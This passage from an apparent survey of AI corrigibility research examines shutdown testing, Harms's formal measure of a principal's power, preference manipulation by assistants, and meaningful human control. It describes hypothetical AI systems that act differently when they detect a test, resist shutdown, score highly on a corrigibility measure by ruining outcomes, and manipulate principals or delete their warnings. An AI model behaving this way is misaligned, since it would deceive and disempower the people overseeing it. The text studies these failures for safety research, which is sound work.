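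The trials must also resemble the situations in which people will use the system. If 1% of real shutdown requests arrive during a kind of long task that the tests never included, and the system ignores all of those requests, it could pass every trial and still fail ten times as often as the statistical limit suggests. More trials of the same kind would make the result look more certain without revealing the problem. Testers can reduce this risk by sampling situations from actual use and deliberately adding rare ones, but a system that behaves differently when it detects a test could still pass.

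Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, so proof cannot fully overcome the limits of sampling. Nayebi imagines an agent that misbehaves only if some arbitrary computer program eventually finishes. Deciding whether that agent is safe would require deciding whether the program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. Nayebi argues that efficient checks are possible if the tester limits the number of steps, but such a check would miss a system that first refused to stop one step after the limit.

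## Measuring how much difference a principal's values make

Carey and Everitt's conditions are pass-or-fail. A tester who types "send" on some days and "hold" on others can measure how much an assistant's behaviour changes, but not how much the change matters to the principal. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure that estimates how much better things turn out, by a given set of values, when the principal's action expresses those values than when it expresses others. In November 2025 he showed that a system could score very highly on this measure by ruining everything, and he withdrew it.

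### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms (2024) wanted a measure of power because he thinks an AI system's only goal should be to empower its principal to correct it, a proposal he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). In *0. CAST*, he describes corrigibility as one simple property that explains obedience, transparency, low impact and willingness to accept shutdown or modification.

The case for a single goal is that other goals can conflict with corrigibility. A system with the goals of curing diseases and accepting correction has a reason to avoid correction, since it might be stopped before it finds a cure. If its only goal were to be correctable, it would not have that reason, and it would still work on cures if its principal asked it to.

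Harms also suggests that a nearly corrigible system would help its developers remove its remaining flaws, whereas most goals give a system a reason to protect itself from change. He is unsure whether this effect would outweigh opposing pressures. He warns that a corrigible system is very open to misuse, because it serves whoever its principal is.

### The formula

A set of values here is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. The measure uses two sets of values, v and w, which are independent random draws from a distribution that Harms calls Q. The principal really holds w. Let f(w, a) be the outcome when the principal holds w but takes an action that expresses a. Then

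power = E[v(f(w, v))] − E[v(f(w, w))]

Both terms measure the outcome's value according to v. The principal's action expresses v in the first term and w in the second, which is the baseline. Harms uses this simplified version for analysis. His full formula also allows for actions that express values imperfectly and for outcomes that depend on chance.

In the first term, the principal holds one set of values but acts on another, as if by mistake. This separates the effect of the action from the effect of the values behind it. Harms had earlier considered comparing the principal's action with doing nothing, but he rejected that idea because a system could watch the principal's body language and, as soon as they did anything, arrange the world to suit them. The principal would get everything they wanted, but which action they chose would make no difference.

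Suppose the principal is equally likely to have values A or B, which favour different outcomes. The favoured outcome is worth 1 to the principal and the other is worth 0. An obedient system always produces the outcome the principal's action requests, so the first term is 1. In the baseline, the action is based on w, which matches v half the time, so the second term is 1/2. The principal's power is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If the outcome is the same whatever the principal does, both terms are 1/2 and the principal has no power.

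| Policy | First term | Baseline | Power | What a principal gets by asking for what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Produce a fixed outcome | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 on average |
| Read the principal's values and ignore the action | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

Unlike a response incentive, the measure has a direction, so the contrary system gets a negative score. A principal who knew about the reversal would have a power of 1/2.

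Harms gives the example of Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, her expected value is 44.5. The baseline is the average value of the three foods, about 13, so her power is about 31. Perfectly reliable servants would raise her power to about 57. Servants who ignored her orders, read her favourite from her body language and always brought it would reduce her power to zero, even though she would always get pizza.

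### Why the values come from a fixed distribution

Q is not the system's estimate of what the principal wants. If it were, the system could raise the principal's measured power by changing how predictable the principal was.

For example, the reporting assistant's principal wants the report sent on 95% of days. Two random draws from that distribution differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so an obedient assistant would score only 0.095. If it could make the principal equally likely to want the report sent or withheld, it would score 0.5. A principal who was certain to want the report sent would have no power under the formula, however obedient the assistant was, because both draws would always be the same.

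Harms therefore fixes the distribution Q in advance and gives simpler value functions a higher probability, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. A uniform distribution works in small examples, but there are usually infinitely many possible value functions. Fixing Q removes the reward for making people's values more random but doesn't stop a system from reshaping those values for other reasons, so his full corrigibility score also penalizes changing them.

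### Shutdown requests

The fixed distribution also affects when a system stops. Suppose that, in a shutdown problem with a single request, the system already knows that the principal wants it to stop. Under Harms's measure, it should still wait for the request before stopping, because stopping early would leave it unable to respond to any other request the principal might have made. A shutdown aligned system would instead stop as soon as continuing became worse for the principal.

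Harms found that this result is less secure over a longer period. If the measure gives every day equal weight, stopping today deprives the principal of an obedient system tomorrow. Tomorrow's values also come from Q, so no evidence about what the principal will want can resolve this conflict. The system might refuse to shut down, or to spend resources that a later principal might want. Harms suggested giving most weight to the present, but regarded this as a starting point for further work.

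### Steering the principal towards easy requests

One reader objected that some requests are easier to satisfy than others, so a system might gain by influencing what people ask for. For example, if pizza is the easiest food to provide, the system could get Alice to order it every time.

Harms replied that this would reduce her power to zero. If she orders pizza whatever her values are, both terms of the formula describe the same outcome, and the difference between them is zero. She can have power only if her action depends on her values.

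This answers the case where the system dictates every order, but not every case of steering. Suppose there are three equally likely sets of values, one favouring pizza, one cake and one broccoli. A kitchen outside the system's control has run out of broccoli and sends nothing to anyone who orders it. A person's favourite food is worth 1 to them. Pizza is worth 0.9 to people who prefer broccoli and 0 to people who prefer cake, and every other combination is worth 0. Without steering, power is 0.34. If the system gets everyone who prefers broccoli to order pizza, power rises to 0.43.

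Steering raises the score here because the people it affects gain more from the switch than an average person would. The formula gives the same score whether the system told them there was no broccoli or frightened them away from ordering it.

### A system that ruins everything

The flaw that Harms published in 2025 arises because a system may know both what the principal really values and what their action expresses. Suppose it ruins everything whenever the two match, and obeys otherwise. Ruin is worth −10 to everyone. With the two equally likely sets of values, there are four cases:

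| Values the principal really holds (w) | Values used to judge the outcome (v) | First term: action expresses v | Baseline: action expresses w | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A | B | 1 | −10 | 11 |
| B | A | 1 | −10 | 11 |
| B | B | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The ruinous system scores −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, compared with 1/2 for the obedient one. It always produces ruin when a principal asks for what they want, as people usually do.

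The subtracted baseline causes this. When v and w are the same, the two terms are identical, so the harm cancels. When they differ, the first term describes a principal who acts against their real values, and in that case the system behaves perfectly. The baseline describes a principal who acts on their real values, so the difference grows as the system treats that principal worse. In this example, if ruin is worth −L, the ruinous system scores 1 + L times as much as the obedient one.

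If a system can produce an outcome that is terrible by almost any values, it can make the baseline bad without identifying v, the values used to judge it. Harms had thought the baseline was safe because the system could not identify v and so could not work against those values. A system that can distinguish the baseline from the situation in the first term also avoids most of the risk Harms had expected, that hurting people in the baseline would lead to hurting them in the first term.

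Hiding the principal's values from the system would have to work almost perfectly. Even if the system read those values correctly only 53% of the time, it would score slightly higher by ruining everything whenever the action matched its reading than by obeying.

### Two repairs

The obvious fix is to remove the baseline and maximise only the first term, E[v(f(w, v))]. The ruinous system then scores −4.5 and the obedient one scores 1.

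Without the baseline, however, a system can score well by producing something that most people would like, whatever the principal asks for. Suppose the principal's words express what they want only 70% of the time, so obeying scores 0.7. If accumulating money and computing power, which are useful for many purposes, is worth 0.8 to everyone, the system would do better by doing that and ignoring the request. The original formula would have given obedience 0.2 and accumulation zero. Harms worries that a system might gather power in this way until the principal's meaning became clear. The system would also have a reason to help the principal speak more clearly, and it would start to obey once the principal's words expressed what they wanted more than 80% of the time.

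His other repair keeps a baseline but draws a third set of values, u, for the principal to hold in it:

power* = E[v(f(w, v))] − E[v(f(u, w))]

In both terms, the principal's action now matches their real values only by chance, so knowing those values no longer helps the system tell the terms apart. The next table compares the three formulas. Its last row describes a system that always gives the principal what they ask for, but in a way that would be worth −10 to anyone with the other set of values.

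| Policy | Original formula | No baseline | Third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Produce a fixed outcome | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ruin everything if action and values match | 5.5 | −4.5 | 1/4 |
| Obey, but harm anyone who wanted otherwise | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

The third set of values removes the ruinous system's advantage, but not that of the system in the last row. Harms noticed in 2024 that his formula rewards making each outcome as bad as possible for people with other values, and called this somewhat worrying. This problem matters even with a single principal, because people make mistakes. If the principal asked for the wrong thing 10% of the time, the obedient system would give them 0.9 on average and score 0.4, while the harmful one would give them −0.1 on average but score 4.4. Harms himself objected that the second repair is more complicated, still subtracts a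 term based on human values, and doesn't cleanly capture what power means.

### What survived the formula

Harms added a note to his 2024 introduction saying that the "attempted formalism failed catastrophically". He now recommends treating the formula only as a cautionary tale and being extremely careful with any objective that subtracts a term meant to reflect human values, even hypothetical ones.

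Harms kept corrigibility as the goal because his argument for it did not depend on the formula. He had said from the start that the formula almost certainly failed to capture what he meant, and he had more confidence in training systems on carefully chosen examples. He still thinks developers could recover more easily from narrowly missing corrigibility than from narrowly missing human values as a whole.

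But Harms has become less confident that developers could reach corrigibility by gradual improvement. A small change to a system need not produce a small change in how corrigible it is, and a nearly corrigible system might need a completely different design to become fully corrigible. Developers might also remove the visible signs of a flaw without removing the flaw. An engineer who stops an engine's grinding noise can run the engine to check whether the fault is gone, but testing a very powerful AI system this way could have irreversible consequences. Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at Harms's institute, persuaded him of several of these points. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early attempt.

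In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) keep the single goal but give no formula for power. They propose training language models whose overriding objective is to empower a designated principal to guide, correct and control them. Rewarding a formal measure of corrigibility is one of the training methods they suggest, along with fine-tuning on examples, human feedback and adversarial training. The paper appeared in June 2025, five months before Harms published the flaw, so it is not a response to that flaw.

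Its appendix instead defines the aim through dozens of short cases. An agent that is told to throw away all the food in a pantry, but donates the unexpired cans, fails because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. An agent that is told to shut down, and complies without protest, passes. In another case, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes them less able to correct the agent. Secretly giving them a drug that stops the desire to drink would increase their power, but the agent is right to suggest the drug openly and accept a refusal. A system that simply maximised the principal's power might give it secretly. Examples can rule out that choice without a general formula for what is wrong with it, but developers then have to rely on the system to generalise correctly to cases the examples don't cover.

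### Counting the goals a person could reach

Potham has also worked on a measure of power that has no subtracted baseline. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many different goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would achieve g if they had that goal. With the parameter value they suggest, the person's power in bits is

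log₂ Σ C(g)²

Squaring the probabilities gives more credit for reliable choices than for gambles. In the two-value case, an obedient system makes both goals achievable and gives the principal log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a fixed outcome gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the principal asks for the wrong thing 10% of the time, obedience gives about 0.7 bits. The system that ruins everything when the principal asks for what they want makes neither goal achievable, and the measure has no baseline against which that failure could count as a gain.

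The system assigns no probabilities to a person's possible goals, so it cannot favour the most likely one. The 2025 version also assumes that people plan for the worst action the system has not ruled out. This rewards the system for making itself predictable by committing in advance, for example by labelling its buttons correctly or promising to respond to certain commands.

However, this measure doesn't distinguish requests from other behaviour that reveals a goal. If the model of human behaviour included body language, servants who read Alice's face could give her as much power as servants who followed her orders. Harms subtracted a baseline partly so that the servants who read her face would score zero.

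In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) extend the measure to many people and give extra weight to those who have little power. They expect corrigibility to follow from this objective, whereas Potham and Harms make corrigibility itself the objective. Heitzig and Potham support their expectation by analysing simplified situations, and they leave tests of the approach to a companion paper.

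## When the AI changes the preferences it responds to

Nearly all the definitions so far take what the principal wants or says as given, and examine how the system responds. A system could satisfy these definitions by creating wants and then fulfilling them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if people's preferences depend on what a system does, satisfying those preferences "shapes people rather than serving them".

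In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes argued that one party can exercise power over another by shaping what the other wants, so that no open conflict arises. He also held that anyone who claims this has happened needs to say what would have happened without that influence. If Lukes is right, an AI system that shapes what people want has power over them even when it does everything they ask.

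### Two assistants that always obey

Suppose the reporting assistant's principal wants the report sent unless a colleague warns that something in it is confidential, which happens on 5% of days. The principal never slips, and the assistant always follows instructions. It also handles the principal's mail and talks to the principal every day. The causal graph is a chain:

Warning sent → Warning read → Wish → Instruction → Action

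A persuading assistant delivers every warning, but it has changed what the principal wants by spending months convincing them that confidentiality doesn't matter. A blocking assistant deletes the warnings. Its principal still cares about confidentiality and would say "hold" after reading a warning, but never reads one.

In the table, a tester sets one variable at a time and records what each assistant does.

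| What the tester sets | Honest assistant | Persuading assistant | Blocking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction = hold | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Wish = hold | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Warning read = yes | Holds | Sends | Holds |
| Warning sent = yes | Holds | Sends | Sends |

Persuasion and deleted mail affect the action only through the instruction, so setting the instruction with do(instruction = hold) hides both, and so does setting the wish. To detect interference, the tester has to change something earlier in the causal chain than the point where the assistant interferes.

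Even then, if the honest assistant's principal had stopped caring about confidentiality after reading a good newspaper article, that assistant's column would look the same as the persuading assistant's. The tester would know that warnings no longer change the principal's mind, but not why.

### How training can reward influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn reward. In their version, the way the person assigns reward can also change. They write θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate the agent's actions.

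The definition of influence compares the agent's policy, π, with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the agent does nothing. A policy influences the person if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

where H is the number of steps. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive, because it includes agents that change people only as a side effect.

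In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at 100. Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over ten steps of conspiracy theories, the first scores −100 and the other nine score 100 each, for a total of 800. Influencing him gives a positive total from the third step on. By his original preferences, the same ten steps total −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly use this kind of scoring, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

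A designer might instead score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts as a sceptic, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back whenever he begins to lose interest. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Scoring by initial preferences can therefore produce something like the blocking assistant, while scoring by current preferences can produce something like the persuading one.

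The paper also proves a general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the agent can permanently change one to the other. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the period is long enough. Suppose changing someone's preferences loses the agent 50 units of reward once, then raises its reward from 1 to 1.1 units a day. The daily gain makes up for the loss after 500 days.

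Planning over a shorter period would remove that incentive, but it can create others. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait even if this gradually destroys the user's trust, whereas a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait.

Commercial motives make this more worrying. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. A system that learns a person's values and vulnerabilities would be well placed to do this.

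### Comparing the principal with someone the AI left alone

Harms tried to rule out such influence in his full corrigibility score. He multiplied the increase in the principal's power due to the system by a measure of similarity between two probability distributions. One describes the values the principal is likely to have under the system's policy, and the other describes the values they would be likely to have if the system did nothing. Similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

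In the same post, Harms acknowledged that this penalty would discourage an AI system even from talking about the history of philosophy. A reader added that the penalty would stop the system from protecting its principal against manipulation by others, perhaps even if the principal asked for protection. Without the system, the manipulators would have succeeded, so protection makes the principal's values differ from the baseline.

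Harms agreed and said the problem was worse, because the system couldn't even give the principal a general means of protection, such as a fortress. In the extreme, it might manipulate the principal on behalf of outsiders who would have manipulated the principal in its absence. He called his version "obviously inadequate". He also conceded that the system would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them, although he still thought corrigibility removed the need to specify them in advance.

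The same difficulty arises when a smoker asks for help to stop wanting cigarettes. Successful help would change what they want, and the penalty doesn't depend on who asked for the change.

The outcome of doing nothing is also unclear. Harms pointed out that people would probably switch off an idle AI system and build another. If the replacement would have changed people's values, the original system would score better by making the same changes itself.

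Carroll and colleagues tested a stricter rule, under which the AI must avoid any influence on a person's preferences and otherwise maximise that person's satisfaction at each step. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was to do nothing.

Harms's penalty, though strict, can miss the blocking assistant. If "values" means what the principal ultimately cares about, the similarity stays at 1, because deleting a warning doesn't change how much the principal cares about confidentiality. Only the part of the score that measures power could then count against the deletion.

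### Limiting the comparison to one step

Harms suggested improving this by comparing values over a single time step. He imagined a machine with a tiny chance of freezing for a minute, and asked what the principal would value if the machine had just frozen. The principal would value roughly what they value now. A system could then build the fortress on request, because in any one minute the principal's values would hardly differ from this baseline. It could also teach philosophy or help the smoker, as long as the changes came gradually.

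But the system would then also lose almost none of its score for gradual manipulation. Suppose a principal has a 50% chance of favouring some plan, and the system raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points a day until it reaches 75% after 250 days. One similarity measure that Harms mentions is exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the baseline is 250 days of inaction, similarity falls to about 0.88, so the system loses 12% of its score. If each day has its own baseline, the system never loses more than 0.0003% of that day's score. Multiplying all 250 daily similarities together would still reduce the score by less than 0.06%.

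*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a period. It measures both shifts against a baseline policy, and notes that the appropriate baseline depends on culture and stage of life. The limit on the total shift would catch slow manipulation, but it could also interrupt a philosophy course that was changing a student's mind about many things, as the student may have hoped it would.

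A reader of Harms's post suggested letting the instruction set the limit on the AI's influence. "Teach me about philosophy" would permit as much influence as such lessons usually have. Harms thought this might work, but worried about a propagandist who rewards AI systems for brainwashing their principals. A system could use its permitted influence to earn the propagandist's reward instead of to teach. The reader replied that the kind of influence should also be typical of the task. That would rule out the trade with the propagandist, but the system would have to recognise what ordinary teaching looks like.

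### Removing the reward for influence

Under a path-specific objective, the designer chooses an arrow in the causal graph, and the system calculates its reward as if its actions had no effect along that arrow. Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case, in which the blocked path runs from the system's first decision to the human's request. To protect preferences, a designer could block the path from the system's actions to what the principal wants. The system would then plan as if those wants developed without its influence.

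This removes the reward for changing someone's preferences, but an AI can still have other reasons to do things that change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him. Once he was a poet, he would hate it, and would rate each further step of that life at −10. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so an assistant that scores his life by the wants he would have had keeps pushing him to write. It is rewarded because he is a poet, even though it gets no reward for the change in his preferences.

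The method handles requests for philosophy lessons fairly well. If the principal already wants the lessons, the system earns reward by providing them and gains nothing from steering the principal towards a particular conclusion. However, it also has no incentive to avoid steering the principal by accident.

It works less well for the smoker. Helping them stop wanting cigarettes would change their behaviour by changing what they want. The designer has blocked that path, so the system gets no credit if they quit.

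The system fails in another way when it protects its principal from a propagandist. It plans for the wants its principal would have had without it, and without it the propagandist would have succeeded. So even if it kept the propagandist away, it would still serve the wants the propagandist meant to create.

### Keeping the principal able to object

Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition is about whether the human requests shutdown when it is needed, so it allows their preferences to change. A system can satisfy it while teaching someone philosophy or helping them give up smoking. The system must also counter outside manipulation that would stop the human from requesting a necessary shutdown, but it need not counter other manipulation.

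The difficulty is that the condition permits more or less manipulation depending on whose values define the human's utility. When we apply the condition to the two obedient assistants, holding the report counts as shutdown and is worth 0. Sending it is worth 1 on ordinary days and −10 when it contains something confidential.

The persuading assistant's principal reads a warning and still says "send". By the principal's original values, sending is worth −10, which is worse than zero, so this is a failure of vigilance. By the values the assistant has instilled, sending is worth 1, so the principal is perfectly vigilant. Carey and Everitt's chatbot example avoids this ambiguity because the chatbot can change what users ask for but not whether they value the conversation.

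The blocking assistant passes under either set of values, for the same reason as the chatbot that gave no warnings. Its uninformed principal can expect 0.45 from sending the report, which is more than from holding it.

A stronger condition could require the system to keep the principal fully informed. But Stuart Armstrong (2018) wrote in *The limits of corrigibility* that even making an AI system's answers informative or accurate was an unsolved problem. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that nobody had yet precisely defined a useful concept of corrigibility.

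### Deciding which changes are acceptable

Some influence is the whole point of a system, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose allowing influence when every preference the person could come to have would favour it. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

expected reward under the policy ≥ expected reward under inaction

for every reward function the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some of these reward functions without doing worse for others.

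This resembles Turner's test for non-obstruction, but Turner lets the person act on each goal, while Carroll and colleagues judge the same course of events by every preference the person might end up with. Their test is much harder to satisfy. Bob's present self objects to conspiracy theories, so the system must not show him any. The possibility that a student will come to regret losing their faith could rule out the philosophy lessons. The test could also rule out protecting someone from the propagandist, if the propagandist would have made them prefer the propagandist's world.

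The paper compares eight objectives, including scoring by final preferences and by a single set of preferences that the designer considers correct. It finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings. Its examples are small and artificial, but they are enough to show that each objective can fail. They also assume that the designer knows how the person's preferences would change. Real designers would have to learn this, which would make the problem harder.

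The mathematics alone may not settle which changes are acceptable. If the story about Bob involved something more worthwhile than conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same for influence that most people would welcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on people whose moral judgements shift while they give feedback to an AI system, likewise concludes that designers need to know what caused a shift. Training should give people's later answers more weight if they have thought harder about the question, but treat the variation as noise if they are answering inconsistently.

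People can also have preferences about how their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model, which can't express these directly. Harms discussed such a case with a reader of his post. On Monday, Max wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI system to rearrange his neurons. Harms argued that, even if this mistrust is unjustified, a corrigible system should follow Max's instructions and leave his desires alone unless he tells it to change them. The reader thought the system should respond to the conflict by asking Max when and how he wanted to be influenced.

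Relying on an instruction brings back the original problem, because a persuasive system might get Max to ask for the change. He could give his instructions before the system can influence him, but he might later have good reasons to revise them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it stops her from acting on what may be her own change of mind, but if it agrees, it may be obeying a preference it helped create.

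## The tracking condition of meaningful human control

Alice has given her assistant two conflicting instructions, and each may express something she really wants. The assistant could instead respond to the reasons for and against the fast food, such as her health and her right to change her mind. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" define control in terms of such reasons. A system's behaviour *tracks* the relevant reasons of the relevant people if the behaviour would have differed had those reasons differed.

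### From weapons to a general account

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that these weapons would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that nobody might be responsible for the deaths they caused. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required.

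Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began to develop an account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on takes part in every attack, but has too little information to control any of them. They also argue that a person can control a system from far away and long before it acts.

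Their account has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a "responsibility gap". The person's responsibility can come from an earlier decision, as it does for a driver who chose to drink and later caused an accident while too drunk to drive safely.

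### The philosophical sources of tracking

Both conditions adapt the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *Responsibility and Control* (1998) argues that for someone to be morally responsible for an action, the process leading to it must be their own and must respond to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, the process must lead them to recognise strong reasons to act differently, and to act on those reasons. Agoraphobia can stop someone's behaviour from responding to a reason they accept. They may see a person in the street who needs help, and agree that helping would be right and carry little risk, but be unable to go outside.

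The person need not be able to bring about those other circumstances. They matter only because they show what the actual process is like, just as whether a glass would break if it fell shows how fragile it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, so the system has to respond to reasons too.

The tracking condition takes its idea of responding from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. A television viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off, and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had won. Play later resumes, and Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost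 this year's final. Nozick says that to know something, a person must believe it if it is true and not believe it if it is false, including in situations that differ somewhat from the actual one.

An image classifier can be right by luck in a similar way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Since it tracks snow rather than wolves, it may classify every new photograph correctly until it gets one of a husky in the snow.

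An autonomous weapon has to track both the facts and people's reasons. If children might be near a target, it must detect them when they are there and respond to the commander's reasons for not attacking them. It would fail the tracking condition if it detected the children perfectly but attacked anyway, or if it was meant to spare them but couldn't detect them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow some errors, and say that people may have to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

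### When a system should refuse an order

A reason can count against an action even if the principal wants it and orders it. Suppose the reporting assistant's principal wants to send a report containing a colleague's medical details, and tells the assistant to send it. The colleague's privacy is a reason not to send it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly say that an automated car should comply with the traffic rules that public authorities set, but possibly not with a driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. If a driver thought a junction was empty and ordered such a car to go through a red light, the car would refuse.

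In the next table, a tester starts with an ordinary report that has a plain header. The principal wants it sent and says "send". The tester then changes only one thing. The assistant in the third row is like the wolf classifier, because it learned from reports in which private material always came with a red header.

| Policy | Contents become private | Principal wants it held | Instruction becomes "hold" | Header turns red |
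|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | Sends | Sends | Holds | Sends |
| Read the wish | Sends | Holds | Sends | Sends |
| Go by the header | Sends | Sends | Sends | Holds |
| Follow the instruction unless the contents are private | Holds | Sends | Holds | Sends |

Only the last assistant tracks the colleague's privacy. It still responds to instructions, as it should, because an instruction from someone entitled to give it is normally a reason to comply, but here the colleague's privacy is a stronger reason not to.

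### An immediate command against a longer-term plan

A person's own reasons can conflict as well. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) discusses a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car's sensors did not recognise the lorry. The driver had ignored several warnings to take back the wheel, and did not brake.

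The driver was in control in the sense that the car was driving itself because he had told it to, and it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention. Even without recognising the lorry, it could have done so by slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a "proximity scale". Proximal reasons, such as an intention to steer right, are simple and close to the system's action. Distal reasons, such as a plan to get home, cover many actions and affect them through more proximal reasons. Laws and social values are even more distal. A reason's place on the scale depends on how close it is to the action compared with other reasons. A rover on Mars responds to an operator's intention to avoid a crater only after about 14 minutes,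 but that intention is still more proximal than the plan for the day.

The scale also helps identify who might be in control, since drivers typically have more proximal reasons, while governments express more distal ones through laws. But it doesn't determine which reason should prevail. A driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital may have a good reason to break a speed limit, even though the law is more distal than the driver's plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers must still make moral choices of this kind.

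### Reasons that move people and reasons that ought to

The 2018 account leaves open which humans' reasons a system should track. They could be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the account to scientific research, interprets it as requiring tracking and tracing for only some of the people involved. But someone has to decide which people and reasons are relevant, so tracking is not value-neutral, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out.

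Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

That verdict seems to treat whatever moves a person as a reason. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) calls these reasons *motivating* and distinguishes them from *normative* reasons, which actually count in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, that belief and desire are her motivating reason. But if it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. On the most common view, motivating reasons are states of mind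 and normative reasons are facts.

Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, although much of the literature refers to intentions and plans. Meaningful human control gets part of its appeal from theories of personal responsibility, which are about normative reasons. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on a motivating reason, namely the desire for a drug and the belief that taking it will satisfy that desire. They lack control because they can't act on their normative reasons to stop.

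The two interpretations often give the same result if the person's longer-term aims count as motivating reasons. The Tesla fails the tracking condition on both, because the lorry was a normative reason to brake and the driver's intention to arrive safely was a motivating reason to avoid a crash. They give different results when the person's deeper aims are bad. If tracking requires responding to normative reasons, the weapon in the unlawful attack fails, because it does not respond to the reasons to spare civilians. The commander is still to blame, so a lack of meaningful human control would no longer imply a responsibility gap.

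They also disagree about the persuading assistant, which convinced its principal that confidentiality doesn't matter. The assistant tracks the principal's motivating reasons but not confidentiality, which still matters whatever the principal now believes.

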